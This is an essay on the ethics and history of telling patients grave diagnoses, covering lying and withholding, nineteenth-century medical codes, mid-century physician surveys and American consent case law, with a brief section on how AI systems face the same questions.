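# Medical truth-telling, breaking bad news, and how an AI should handle grave prognoses

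## What is bad news, and what can be done with it?

Medical truth-telling concerns what doctors have a duty to tell patients about their illnesses. The hardest cases are those of patients who will die of their illness. For most of the history of Western medicine, doctors hid fatal prognoses from patients and thought this was kind. Most American doctors now disclose them, and medicine has developed methods for doing so. The subject draws on medical ethics, the philosophy of lying, and several decades of surveys of doctors and patients.

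Suppose a 62-year-old man goes to hospital with pain in his upper abdomen, thinking he has gallstones. His doctor has a scan showing pancreatic cancer that has spread to the liver, and she knows no treatment will cure it. Before she sits down, he asks, "Is it serious?"

### Bad news, diagnosis and prognosis

Robert Buckman, a cancer doctor in Toronto, defined bad news as information that "adversely and seriously affects an individual's view of his or her future". *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000), which sets out a six-step protocol for breaking bad news, gives this definition and adds that the news's impact depends on what the person was expecting. A scan that shows cancer is terrible news for a man who expects gallstones, but a man who watched his brother die of the same cancer and had guessed the diagnosis might not be very surprised. The doctor cannot know which reaction to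 expect until she finds out what the patient thinks is wrong.

The definition also helps explain why people are tempted to conceal bad news. The man already has cancer, but his view of his future is still intact, and will stay that way for a while if she says nothing.

She has to tell him both the diagnosis and the prognosis. The diagnosis names the disease, which is pancreatic cancer that has spread to the liver. The prognosis is the expected course of the disease. According to Macmillan Cancer Support's *What is a cancer prognosis?*, it can include the chance of cure, the chance that the cancer will return, and how long someone might live with a cancer that doctors cannot cure. A prognosis is usually less certain than a diagnosis. The National Cancer Institute's *Understanding Cancer Prognosis* describes it to patients as "an educated guess", because the statistics behind it come from large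 groups of people, some of whom had older treatments. The doctor is sure that her patient cannot be cured, but unsure how long he will live.

Doctors can disclose a diagnosis and withhold the prognosis, which seems to be the harder part to discuss. When Baile and his co-authors polled people at a symposium for cancer specialists in 1998, only 4% said discussing the diagnosis was their most difficult task, while about 45% said it was talking about the end of active treatment. The respondents had chosen to attend a session on breaking bad news, so the figures may not hold for the whole profession, but the gap is large. The man asked whether it was serious, which is a question about prognosis, and "You have a tumour in your pancreas" would give him only a diagnosis.

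### Seven possible replies

On the traditional definition, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe to be false, intending that person to believe it. A doctor who misreads the scan and tells the man he is fine has made a mistake but has not lied, because the doctor believes the statement. To deceive, traditionally, is to cause a false belief on purpose, knowing or believing it to be false. A doctor can do this without making a false statement, but it counts as deception only if the man ends up with the false belief. If he sees through a lie, the doctor has still lied but has not deceived him. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, distinguishes withholding information from both lying and deceiving.

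| Reply | What the doctor does | Does it deceive him? |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | "No, it's an inflammation. It will settle." | Yes, if he believes it |
| Misleading truth | "We've found what's causing the pain, and we can do a lot for pain." | Yes, if he draws the conclusion she intends |
| Evasion | "Let's get you comfortable first." | Sometimes |
| Silence | She says nothing about the scan and books his next appointment. | Usually, in a hospital |
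| Open withholding | "There's something on the scan we need to talk through properly. We can do it now, or this afternoon when your wife is here." | No |
| Answer to the question asked | "Yes, I'm afraid it is." Then she waits. | No, unless she sees him misunderstand and lets it pass |
| Full disclosure | "Yes. It's cancer of the pancreas, and it has spread to your liver. We can't cure it. Treatment may give you more time, probably months." | No |

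Philosophers call a misleading truth a palter. Cox and Fritz (2016), in *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies*, give an example from ordinary hospital practice. Two patients have the same condition after a heart attack. One doctor tells her patient that he has "heart failure", and he becomes very anxious. The other tells hers that he has a bit of fluid on the lungs because his heart is not pumping quite strongly enough, and he leaves content, thinking his illness is much milder. Neither doctor has said anything false, but the second deceived her patient if she chose her words to make him underestimate his illness.

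Evasion is harder to classify. A doctor who says "Let's get you comfortable first" asserts nothing about the scan, and an alert patient will notice that she hasn't answered him. But if she says "It's too early to tell" while holding the scan, she is lying about what she knows, though not about his body. This kind of lie is plausible because there is nearly always some uncertainty. The encyclopedia article *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of* cites Kathryn Taylor's observation that doctors diagnosing cancer often exaggerate their uncertainty to soften the blow.

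Philosophers disagree about whether silence can deceive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that a person can deceive by omission, such as by letting someone go on believing something false. Others reply that leaving people ignorant is not deceiving them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the reply with the capital of Estonia: not knowing what it is differs from thinking it is Riga. The man with the scan is like someone who thinks it is Riga, because he already believes, wrongly, that he has gallstones, and the doctor's silence will confirm that belief. Cox and Fritz cite the philosopher Piers Benn's test, under which concealment becomes deceptive when people would reasonably expect the speaker to reveal the information. A man who has just had a scan expects his doctor to mention a cancer, and if she doesn't, he will conclude that there isn't one. Silence can even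 be a lie where people have agreed beforehand what it means. If a clinic tells its patients "we'll ring only if we find something", not ringing tells them that it found nothing.

Open withholding avoids this. The doctor leaves a fact unsaid but makes clear to the patient that there is more to know and that he can ask for it. Professional rules permit this and come close to requiring it. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, says in *Decision making and consent* that a doctor who delays sharing information needed for a decision should let the patient know there is more to discuss, arrange to share it, and record the reason for the delay. The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar position in *Withholding Information from Patients* (2022). Doctors may convey information over time, but outside emergencies they may not withhold it without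 the patient's knowledge or consent.

Still, a doctor who openly withholds information can keep back the details but can hardly hide that the news is bad. *The Right Not to Know* (Davies and Savulescu, 2020) compares open withholding to asking a traveller whether he would like to know if the bridge ahead is safe: "the asking does the telling". Even a phrase like "we need to talk this through properly" suggests something serious, since nobody says it about gallstones.

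Answering "Yes, I'm afraid it is" lets the man set the pace, because he can choose whether to ask the next question. But if he has gallstones in mind, he may take "serious" to mean an operation. If she sees this on his face and doesn't correct him, her answer is true but misleading, so she has to check what he understood.

Full disclosure has to mean disclosing everything relevant, since no doctor can tell a patient everything. Cox and Fritz point out that nobody would blame a doctor for not mentioning the colour of the patient's socks. The GMC's list of what patients usually need includes the diagnosis, the prognosis, the uncertainties in both, and the options, among them doing nothing. Going through all of it deceives nobody, but it may be far more than a patient who asked a three-word question can take in at one sitting.

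### Is a lie worse than the other ways of deceiving?

Cox and Fritz conclude that intentionally withholding relevant information needs the same justification as a lie. They imagine two boys in hospital in late December. One asks his doctor whether he will be home for Christmas, and the doctor says yes, though he is sure the boy won't be. The other chatters about Christmas dinner but never asks, and his doctor, who thinks it unrealistic, says nothing. Both doctors want to spare a child, and both children end up believing the same false thing. Cox and Fritz can find no reason to judge the doctors differently.

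This seems mostly right where the silent doctor means the false belief to continue. One practical difference is that the second boy can still ask, and his doctor will then have to choose, whereas the first boy has already asked and has no reason to ask again. The argument also doesn't rule out merely withholding information, because a patient who knows there is more to hear has not acquired a false belief.

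Laypeople seem to draw the line at lying more sharply than Cox and Fritz do. In *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, Pugh, Kahane and colleagues (2015) asked 200 Americans about an 85-year-old woman with terminal cancer and a few weeks to live, whose family wants the doctor not to tell her. Only 7% found it acceptable for the doctor to lie, while 33.5% accepted saying nothing unless she asked, 47.5% accepted telling her the full truth, and 70% accepted giving her the basic truth with room for questions. In a second case, a man with motor neurone disease who might live for a few years, 95.5% accepted the full truth. It is hard to know why the answers differed, because the cases differ in several ways, including that no family asks for concealment in the second and the man has more time to plan for. Respondents were also judging how a doctor may treat somebody else, which they may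 approve of more easily than the same treatment for themselves. When asked in the abstract whether a lie is worse than a misleading truth, about two in five thought so and about as many saw no moral difference.

### The values at stake

The oldest reason for concealment is to prevent harm. The man will be frightened, and he may despair or refuse treatment that could help. Doctors called their claimed right to withhold information on these grounds therapeutic privilege. Little of it survives in the British rules. The GMC allows a doctor to withhold information that would cause serious harm, but the doctor should take legal advice first, and the risk that the patient might become upset or decide against treatment is not enough. Concealment can also cause harm, because a man who believes he has gallstones may spend his last good months waiting to feel better.

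The man also has to decide whether to have chemotherapy that cannot cure him, and he may want to see to his will or bring forward a visit to his daughter. He can't give informed consent to the chemotherapy, meaning permission based on knowing what bears on the choice, if he doesn't know what the drugs are for. His need to make these decisions creates a duty to disclose, which goes beyond the duty not to deceive. *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of* points out that one can avoid every lie and still disclose very little, and that the duty to disclose depends on one's role. A hospital porter who happened to see the scan ought not to lie to the man about it but, unlike the doctor, has no duty to find him and tell him.

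Lying to dying patients also affects whether other patients can trust their doctors. Most people who ask a doctor "Is it serious?" want to hear "no", and for some of them, such as those with gallstones, that is the true answer. If doctors also say "no" to the dying, patients who aren't seriously ill have less reason to believe it.

The fourth value, the right not to know, can conflict with disclosure even when nobody is being paternalistic. Article 10 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997) gives people the right to know what information has been collected about their health, and the right to have a wish not to know respected. The palliative care staff interviewed for Björk's *It is very hard to just accept this* (2024) tended to treat the right not to know as self-evident. Davies and Savulescu think it needs limits. In their view it binds only professionals,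 so a relative who lets the truth slip has not violated it. They answer the objection that a person cannot use his autonomy to stay ignorant by distinguishing decisions about whether to receive information from decisions that use it. Someone with Huntington's disease in the family can learn what the disease does and what he risks by not being tested, then make a well-informed choice not to find out whether he has it. A patient who refuses to hear more than that "something has come up" is in a much weaker position, because he has little idea what he is refusing.

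A patient's refusal of information can be hard to honour in practice. *Navigating patients' refusal of information in clinical practice* (Lindberg, 2026) describes an invented but realistic patient, Martha, who is 76, on dialysis, and has at most a year to live. She tells her doctors that she wants to know nothing and that they should decide. She may mean what she says, or she may be afraid of a painful death that they could prevent. She may want to hear about pain relief but not about how long she has left, or she may change her mind next month. The staff cannot find out without raising the subject she has asked them to drop. The need for consent also limits the right to refuse information. Under the GMC's rules, nobody else can decide for an adult with capacity, and a patient who wants no details still needs some basic information before treatment can go ahead.

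The man with the scan asked "Is it serious?", which is some evidence that he wants to know. But people also ask this hoping to hear that it isn't, and his question doesn't show whether he wants to know how long he has. This is why the *SPIKES* protocol includes an invitation step, in which the doctor asks how much the patient would like to hear.

### Why the case tests AI care

Caring about someone can be a reason to tell them a hard truth or to withhold it. Doctors cared about their patients, yet in surveys from 1950 to 1970, Baile and colleagues report, most thought it inhumane to tell patients that they had cancer. So wanting an AI system to care about its users does not settle what it should answer when a man pastes in his scan report and asks the same question, as people now do. The system also lacks some of what a doctor relies on. It usually cannot see the man's face, and it cannot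 promise to sit down with him and his wife this afternoon, which is the sort of promise that makes open withholding honest. It may not know whether the person typing is the patient, his daughter or a medical student. It is also unclear whether the system has the doctor's duty to disclose or only the porter's duty not to deceive.

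## Why did doctors conceal grave diagnoses?

Doctors have advised one another to conceal bad news since antiquity. *Decorum*, a guide to professional manners in the collection of Greek medical texts that carries Hippocrates' name, tells doctors to hide most things from the patient during treatment and to reveal nothing about the patient's present or future condition, because many patients had got worse after hearing it. Another passage, translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Doctors, Don't Gossip!*, warns doctors to say only what is needed, since gossip invites criticism of the treatment. Later writers appealed to both the patient's health and the doctor's reputation. Another treatise in the collection, however, recommends predicting the course of an illness at the bedside, because people will trust a doctor who sees what is coming.

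The old medical codes covered harm, killing, sex with patients and confidentiality but, as Drane points out in *Honesty in Medicine*, contained little about truth. Christian teaching was stricter in principle. Augustine and Aquinas held that every lie is a sin, but the confessors who judged particular cases came to regard a doctor's kind lie to a worried patient as a good act. According to *Talking to patients about cancer*, a *BMJ* editorial, in 1672 the French physician Samuel de Sorbière considered the idea of telling patients the truth, thought it might seriously damage medical practice, and concluded that it would not catch on.

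### Percival and the American code

Thomas Percival, a doctor in Manchester, made a more careful case for lying in his *Medical Ethics* (1803). He divided the duty of truthfulness into what a doctor owes the listener as a matter of justice and what he owes his own sincerity and character. Percival imagined the father of a large family asking a question whose true answer might kill him. The truth normally benefits the person who receives it, but here it would injure the man, his family and the public, so Percival held that the man's right to it is suspended and even "annihilated". Only the doctor's attachment to his own truthfulness remains, and Percival believed a good man would give that up for the patient's sake. He thought such emergencies were rare, and he warned doctors to guard against the damage lying might do to their characters.

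Percival ended with two stories. Arria, a Roman whose husband was sick, hid their son's death from him by cheerfully saying that the boy had slept well and was better. Lady Russell had just lost one daughter when another, who was in childbed, asked after her sister. Lady Russell, having seen the dead daughter in her coffin, answered, "I have seen your sister out of bed to-day." Percival noted that her words were true, but he used both stories to support the same conclusion.

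Percival's rules for ordinary practice became American policy. In 1847 the Philadelphia meeting that founded the American Medical Association adopted a national code submitted by a committee of seven doctors. The National Medical Convention's *Report of the Committee Appointed under the 6th Resolution* contains the text as the committee submitted it. Section 4, on bad news, follows Percival almost word for word.

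It begins by warning doctors not to be "forward to make gloomy prognostications", because these "savor of empiricism", which meant quackery. A doctor who predicts death looks brilliant if the patient recovers and accurate if he doesn't, so a gloomy forecast could make his services seem more important. When the danger is real, the doctor should give "timely notice" to the patient's friends, a word that then included relatives. He should tell the patient only "if absolutely necessary", and even then should leave the task to someone else with enough judgement and delicacy if he can. The news is especially alarming from a doctor, whose role is to be "the minister of hope and comfort to the sick".

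The end of the section has no counterpart in Percival's version. The committee wrote that a doctor's words and bedside manner can shorten a sick person's life just as his treatment can, even when he means no harm. Doctors therefore have a "sacred duty" to avoid everything that tends to discourage a patient. This goes well beyond Percival's example of the father of a large family. Percival considered the truth dangerous only in an emergency, while the committee thought any discouraging remark or worried look might be. The section neither allows lying nor forbids it. A doctor could follow it by staying silent or evasive until the patient asked him directly, but then he had to decide for himself what the duty required.

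Other parts of the code help explain why the committee saw so little need to tell the patient. The code required patients to describe their illnesses "faithfully and unreservedly" and to obey the doctor promptly, regardless of their own "crude opinions". When two doctors consulted, they were to confer in private and then give the patient whatever opinions they thought proper. Since the patient had no part in choosing the treatment, he didn't need a prognosis for that purpose. He might still need one to put his affairs in order, but presumably the committee expected his friends to see to that.

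### The argument over lying

Worthington Hooker, a doctor in Norwich, Connecticut, made the most thorough early objection. His *Physician and patient* (1849) quoted Percival's defence of lying at length and gave seven practical arguments against it. The book was a commentary on the 1847 code and the only comprehensive work on medical ethics by an American in that century. Hooker granted that doctors who lie to the sick often do so from the kindest motives, but he argued that the lies don't work.

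Hooker argued that doctors who lie assume the truth would do harm, but they can't know this beforehand, and frank doctors had found that it often did none. They also assume the lie won't be discovered. With relatives and children going in and out of the sickroom, it usually is, and the discovery does more damage than frankness would have done. His best case is a farmer's daughter whose arm was torn to pieces in a threshing machine. Her father told his wife, who was ill in bed, that the girl had hurt a finger. When she pressed him, he said it was a hand. By the time Hooker reached her, the mother was sure that the girl was dead or dying. He told her that he would have to amputate above the elbow and that the child would live. She still grieved, but she became calmer, because the truth was less terrible than what she had imagined.

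A doctor who has lied also finds it hard to reassure patients afterwards. One of Hooker's patients, very ill but likely to recover, refused to believe him because "Physicians always talk in this way". He asked whether he had ever deceived her family in his years as its doctor. She admitted that he hadn't, and he reports that she cheered up at once and got well. He added that if the profession adopted Percival's exception as an open rule, frightened patients would suspect that it applied to them, and the lies would stop working. Doctors would then have to hold that lying was right but admitting it was wrong, which he thought absurd.

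Nobody could set a limit to the exception either, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of a lie. Hooker told of a captive who lied to his captors, sending them to a place he was certain was empty, but they found five men there and seized them. So Percival was wrong to think that a lie would compromise only the doctor's own truthfulness.

Hooker's view of silence was much closer to the code's. He thought a doctor could keep back a fatal prognosis if he could do it "by fair and honest means". If a patient asked whether he would recover, Hooker suggested replying that it is difficult to decide, that the patient is very sick, that only God knows the outcome, and that the doctor hopes the remedies will help. He once refused to tell a dying man that a spell of relief would be short, although he expected the man to die very soon and the man's friends urged him to speak. The man took encouragement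 and lived for several more weeks. By Piers Benn's test of reasonable expectation, this silence comes close to deception. Hooker would probably have answered that his forecast was too unreliable to count as a truth he was hiding, and in this case it was wrong about the timing.

Nine years later, Oliver Wendell Holmes, the Harvard doctor and essayist, defended the occasional lie, though his ordinary rule was similar to Hooker's. In his *Valedictory Address* (1858), he called lying the great temptation of doctors and told Harvard's medical graduates that the rule was plain speaking "with plenty of discreet silence". But he rejected an absolute ban on lying, arguing that a lie is a poison and that doctors rightly give arsenic and strychnine in certain cases. If a schoolhouse were on fire, he said, a sensible person would get the children downstairs on some pretence, because the truth would cause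 a rush and crush twenty of them to death.

The fire is a good counterexample to an absolute ban, but it isn't much like a fatal illness. The teacher has to deceive the children for only five minutes and can then explain, while a doctor who lies to a dying patient may have to keep lying for months, with the relatives' help, as the patient feels himself getting worse. Hooker's points about discovery and lost trust are strongest in this situation. Holmes seems to have favoured concealment more as he grew older. According to *A half century of electronic fetal monitoring and bioethics*, he advised another graduating class in 1871 to conceal almost everything from patients.

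Richard Cabot, a doctor at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, tried to settle the question by telling the truth. In "The Use of Truth and Falsehood in Medicine" (1903), which he called an experimental study, he described doing so in situations where his training had taught him to lie. He reported that he had yet to find a case in which a lie did not do more harm than good. Cabot thought doctors had a duty to leave the patient with a true impression, not just to say things that were literally true, which rules out Lady Russell's answer as well as Arria's. He recommended giving a straight answer to a straight question, but not pressing facts on people who hadn't asked.

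Cabot had no comparison group and judged the results himself, but he had tried the policy he was arguing for. He also had a practical reason to want patients to believe him. *Private Practice* (Crenner, 2005), a history of Cabot's medical office, describes a period in which doctors were asking patients to accept increasingly potent and risky treatments.

Ellen White, a founder of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, also objected on religious grounds. In *The Ministry of Healing* (1905), she complained that many doctors gave patients false hope and let them die unwarned. A comforting lie could deprive someone of the chance to repent before dying, a far greater loss than a few well-spent weeks. Hooker, who was religious himself, was less sure that being certain of death did patients spiritual good. He thought it often produced a calm fatalism that their friends mistook for faith.

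### How good were the reasons?

By the twentieth century the case for concealment rested mainly on four claims: that the shock of bad news can kill, that hope helps the sick, that doctors know too little to tell the truth, and that patients don't want to hear it. Mack Lipkin, a doctor, argued the case strongly in *Newsweek* in *On Telling Patients the Truth* (1979), but by then his was a minority position. Three months earlier, *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (Novack et al., 1979) had reported that 97% of the doctors who replied preferred to tell patients they had cancer.

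Doctors used stories to support the claim that shock kills. Holmes told of an old gentleman who fell senseless on hearing that Napoleon had returned from Elba, a father who died on learning that his sons had been crowned at Olympia, and a man in New Hampshire who dropped dead at the news that he was the new town clerk. The last two had received good news, of a kind nobody proposed concealing. At most, the stories show that strong emotion of any kind can be dangerous.

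Holmes's medical example was a young man with advanced tuberculosis. Holmes had already found cavities in his lungs and "death waiting at the door" when the man asked whether he had tubercles there. Holmes said yes. The man and his wife wept and would not be comforted, and he died six weeks later. Holmes never questioned that hearing the truth had contributed to the man's death, but a man that ill might well have died within six weeks anyway.

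Tomori, Angelos and Bennett, in *Communication* (2001), retell a similar story from a Philadelphia doctor in the 1950s. The patient seemed healthy until he learned he had cancer, then lost interest in life and steadily declined. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the disease. A doctor is also likely to remember such a patient better than the ones who heard the news and carried on.

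Opponents of concealment told similar stories. Hooker described a woman who learned by accident, from a child, that a friend had died in an epidemic, and he suggested that the shock had helped to kill her when she caught the disease herself. *Should a Doctor Tell?* describes a young man with disseminated sclerosis, now called multiple sclerosis, whose specialist had told only the relatives. He found out by chance two years later, with disastrous effects on his peace of mind and general condition. Single cases also can't show whether, if shock is dangerous, people are safer hearing the truth from a doctor who has chosen the moment or finding it out later by chance.

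Hoerr, a surgeon at the Cleveland Clinic, drew on about a thousand patients with malignant disease in *Thoughts on What to Tell the Patient with Cancer* (1963), and knew of no suicide that had resulted from telling one of them the diagnosis. This is evidence against the claim, which relatives had made to him, that a patient would kill himself if he knew. It doesn't show that telling was safe for everyone, because Hoerr chose whom to tell and might not have heard of every death.

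The claim about hope is harder to test. Nineteenth-century doctors could cure few serious diseases, and encouragement was one of the things they could offer. Lipkin added an argument from placebos, treatments with no specific physical action on the illness, which he called some of the most powerful agents in medicine. He thought suggestion could alter the function of most organs and could even kill. Even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that a man who believes he has gallstones will live longer with pancreatic cancer than a man who knows the truth, and Lipkin described no patient who had lived longer because he didn't know his diagnosis. Hooker credited hope with prolonging his dying patient's life, but the forecast may simply have been wrong. Hope also doesn't have to be false. Hoerr tried to preserve it by never estimating closely how long a patient would live, and by pointing out that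 there was always something more to do for the suffering.

The claim about uncertainty had the strongest support. Holmes told his students that of fifty men with the same amount of organic disease, twenty might die, twenty might linger indefinitely, and ten might never know that anything was wrong. *The Medical Conscience* (1906), an unsigned editorial, called it "brutal and inhuman" to tell a dying patient of his condition in so many words, and added that the diagnosis might be wrong. Lipkin thought language made the uncertainty worse. Some cancers had a cure rate of 99% and others less than 1%, so one patient takes the word "cancer" to mean a curable disease and another takes it to mean certain death. He quoted the Harvard physiologist L. J. Henderson, who thought it absurd to speak of telling a patient the whole truth, because doing so is impossible.

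Drane accepts that nobody can convey the whole truth about a disease, but he thinks the doctor's problem is deciding which of the things she does know to tell an anxious patient. Doubts about complete knowledge don't help her with that. Uncertainty is also a reason not to reassure. A doctor who can't be sure that a patient will die can't be sure that he will recover either, and she would need to know more to say "It will settle" than to say "I'm worried about this". Hooker appealed to uncertainty as often as anyone, and it led him to recommend saying "I cannot tell".

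Lipkin gave examples of patients who didn't want to know. A distinguished philosopher asked him for the truth but said that the one thing he couldn't take was cancer. The philosopher had cancer, and had watched his mother die slowly of it over two years. Several of Lipkin's patients who were themselves doctors had indicated that they wouldn't want to know about a fatal illness. Doctors have good reason to take such wishes seriously, but these examples show only that some patients feel this way. Surveys in the 1950s had already found that large majorities of patients wanted to know.

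Doctors often guessed how patients felt about hearing a diagnosis instead of asking them. Time magazine reported that Charles Lund, a Boston cancer specialist, thought that if a doctor abruptly announced, "This is cancer," eight patients in ten might consent to surgery, but half of those might never forgive the doctor's brutality. These figures look like estimates rather than counts, and they concern bluntness more than truth-telling, since Lund believed that avoiding the truth might be just as bad. Hoerr took the question "I don't have cancer, do I?" as a sign that the patient did not want to hear yes. He may often have been right, but a frightened person who badly wants an answer might ask in the same way.

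Lipkin held that the crucial question about a deception is whether the doctor meant it to benefit the patient or himself. Earlier writers had been fairly open about the doctor's self-interest. *Humbugging in Medicine* (1897) complained that a patient soon leaves a doctor who takes her into his confidence, and *The Medical Conscience* warned that plain speaking to a heavy drinker would drive him to a more discreet doctor. Neither example involves a dying patient, but a doctor with a living to earn would have felt the same pressure when treating one. Lipkin's test is hard for a doctor to apply to himself, because if he dreads the conversation and sincerely believes that silence is kind, he can't easily tell which motive is keeping him quiet.

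### What doctors did in the 1950s and 1960s

*The Truth about Truth-Telling in American Medicine* (Sisk, Frankel and colleagues, 2016) describes the intentional withholding of information as the accepted norm for most of American history. It was still the norm when cancer doctors began to debate it openly. In a 1950s radio series for doctors, described in WNYC's *The Approach to the Cancer Patient and His Family*, the New York surgeon Harold Sage asked, "Is the truth a necessity?" and answered that it depended on the patient's personality, education, beliefs, age and faith.

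Two surveys measured how common concealment was. One, published in 1953 by William Fitts and I. S. Ravdin, covered doctors in Philadelphia (444 according to Tomori and colleagues, 442 according to other sources). Most did not regularly discuss the diagnosis with cancer patients, and many thought that doctors who did should use another word for cancer.

Donald Oken's survey, published in 1961, became the better known. In it, 219 doctors at Michael Reese Hospital in Chicago answered questions about what they told cancer patients and what had led them to that policy. About 90% preferred not to tell a patient the diagnosis. Even the doctors who did tell often avoided "cancer" and "malignancy" and spoke of a "lesion", a "mass" or a "growth". One hospital can't represent the whole country, but the Philadelphia survey found a similar tendency. Doctors in Detroit used euphemisms too. Stan Winokur,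 a medical student on a cancer ward there in 1967, remembered introducing patients to the professor as having a "mitotic lesion". "Mitotic" refers to cell division, so the phrase was accurate, but most patients would not have learned from it that they had cancer.

The doctors in Oken's survey said they based their policy mainly on clinical experience. Oken doubted this because their other answers suggested that emotional and personal factors had determined the policy in advance. He concluded that the doctors' reasons had no scientific basis and that researchers should study the outcomes of different ways of telling patients.

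The appeal to experience also has a problem. A doctor who never tells patients their diagnosis may find them reasonably cheerful, but he can't compare them with patients he has told. The few who do know may have found out by accident, which is probably the worst way to learn.

Hoerr suspected something like this of a distinguished teacher he had heard declare that a cancer patient should never know the diagnosis. He could only assume that the man had treated few such patients, all of them too near death for the conversation to help. Hiding the diagnosis from a woman who had lost a breast, or a man who had to be persuaded to have an arm amputated, would have been harder. Hoerr himself had once hidden a diagnosis of stomach cancer from an industrialist because the patient's wife insisted. The patient found out when his own company's insurance form, which listed the diagnosis, crossed his desk.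 At his first visit after the operation, he smiled and asked Hoerr why he had lied.

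## What made American doctors start telling?

In 1977 Dennis Novack and his colleagues gave the questionnaire from Donald Oken's Chicago survey to 699 medical staff at a university hospital, and 264 replied. About 90% of Oken's doctors had preferred not to tell a cancer patient the diagnosis, while 97% of Novack's preferred to tell. *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* called this "a complete reversal of attitude".

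The two percentages are only roughly comparable. The surveys covered different hospitals in different cities, so part of the gap may reflect where the doctors worked. Only 38% of the staff replied to the later survey, and doctors who favoured telling may have been more likely to answer. But even if every doctor who didn't reply favoured concealment, about 37% of the staff preferred to tell, against roughly 10% in Oken's survey, so the low response rate can't explain the whole gap. A bigger limitation is that the doctors described their own policy, and nobody checked it against what they did with patients. Two surveys sixteen years apart also can't show whether opinion changed steadily or within a year or two.

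According to *Promoting patient participation in the cancer consultation*, a 1999 paper, all of Novack's respondents endorsed the patient's right to know the diagnosis. So even the few who preferred not to tell seem to have seen their silence as an exception to this right, which the American code of 1847 did not include.

### Clinical experience on both sides

Both groups of doctors named clinical experience as the main ground for their policy. This is odd, because the policies were opposites.

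Perhaps neither group had learned much from experience. Oken's doctors had few patients who knew the truth to compare with the rest, and Novack's had few who didn't know it. A doctor who tells all his patients, and sees them weep and then get on with their lives, concludes that telling works.

Both groups may also have been right about what they had seen. A patient who learned the truth in 1961 may have learned it by accident, from people who then refused to discuss it. By 1977, a patient was more likely to hear it from a doctor who had a plan and would come back the next day. Telling patients may have gone badly in the 1960s and better in the 1970s, because its effects depend partly on what people do afterwards.

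Novack and his colleagues concluded that although doctors had changed their practice, they were still relying on "emotion-laden personal conviction" and not on properly designed studies. Novack's respondents also thought they were less likely to change their policy or be swayed by research than Oken's had.

The 1977 doctors did, however, give more weight to their training in medical school and hospital. Richard Cabot had been trained to lie, but by the 1970s students were apparently learning to tell patients the truth. This helps explain how the new policy spread, but something must first have changed the teachers' minds.

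### Better treatment

Better treatment is the most obvious possible explanation. When most people thought cancer meant death, a doctor who used the word was in effect telling the patient she would die. Once doctors had treatments to offer, they could follow the diagnosis with a plan. They also needed the patient's cooperation, since someone who believes she has a harmless lump won't readily put up with months of drugs that make her sick. The dates fit reasonably well, as doctors began to cure some patients with Hodgkin's disease and childhood leukaemia in the 1960s by combining drugs.

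But an available treatment doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make doctors tell. *In the Literature* (1999), an article in the AMA's ethics journal, describes a 1991 study of 1,171 women in Italian general hospitals who had operable breast cancer. Only 47% reported being told they had cancer. Some of the others may have forgotten or misunderstood, but a quarter of their doctors admitted not giving accurate information. These women had a treatable disease and a choice between losing the breast and having only part of it removed. The article's author, who had come to take an American perspective, wondered how they could have had no part in that decision.

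The explanation also covers only some patients. Pancreatic cancer that had spread to the liver was no more curable in 1977 than in 1961, so a doctor who told patients the truth only because he could help them would have kept hiding that diagnosis.

Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease, is a clearer case because no treatment could stop it, so better treatment can't have been the reason for telling patients. A predictive test using the drug levodopa became available in the early 1970s, and tests based on genetic markers followed in 1983. Andrew Jameton's encyclopedia article *Information Disclosure, Ethical Issues of* reports that some doctors considered withholding the results of such tests because they thought knowing would burden patients more than it helped them. Genetic counsellors tended to find that the results helped families make long-range plans, and they worked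 with organised patient groups and came to agree on testing and disclosure. The Huntington Disease Society of America's 1989 guidelines recommended counselling before the test and again before the result, and a thorough check for suicide risk in people whose judgement was impaired. People who come forward for a test have usually decided that they want to know, so this case doesn't show what doctors would tell a patient who hadn't asked.

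### Consent law

The law gave doctors a different reason to tell. A doctor who got a patient's consent to an operation while hiding its risks could have to pay damages if it harmed her.

The phrase "informed consent" entered American case law in 1957, in the California Court of Appeal's decision in *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo was 55 and had severe cramps in his legs. To look for a blockage, doctors injected dye into his aorta through a needle in his back, and he woke the next morning with his legs permanently paralysed. His doctors admitted that they had not explained the dangers. The court held that a doctor must not withhold facts a patient needs to consent intelligently, or play down known dangers to obtain consent. It also allowed the doctor some discretion, because a list of every remote risk might frighten an anxious patient out of a low-risk operation.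 The court overturned Salgo's award of $213,355, mainly because the trial judge had misdirected the jury on negligence.

Three years later the Kansas Supreme Court decided the case of Irma Natanson (Open Casebook's *Legal Foundations* reprints the opinion). After an operation for breast cancer, she had radiation treatment with cobalt, which was then fairly new, and sued over severe injuries to her chest. Her radiologist knew he was "taking a chance" but, according to the record before the court, had told her nothing about the danger. The court said the law starts from "thorough-going self determination" and ordered a new trial.

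The opinion was much less bold about bad news. It limited the duty to what a reasonable medical practitioner would disclose in similar circumstances, and most of the doctors in Oken's survey, published the following year, preferred not to disclose cancer. A doctor who said "lesion" instead of "cancer" could have called colleagues to testify that they did the same. The Kansas court also thought there was "probably a privilege" to withhold a cancer diagnosis from an unstable or severely depressed patient if hearing it would seriously jeopardise her recovery. It mentioned several articles on the subject, including one by Charles Lund, the Boston cancer specialist who had worried that patients might never forgive a brutal announcement.

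*Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dealt with this weakness. Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI typist with pain between his shoulder blades. His surgeon proposed spinal surgery. When Canterbury's mother telephoned to ask whether it was serious, the surgeon said "not anymore than any other operation". He knew that about 1% of these operations ended in paralysis, but he thought it bad practice to say so, because patients might refuse surgery they needed. Canterbury fell out of his hospital bed the day after the operation and was paralysed within hours.

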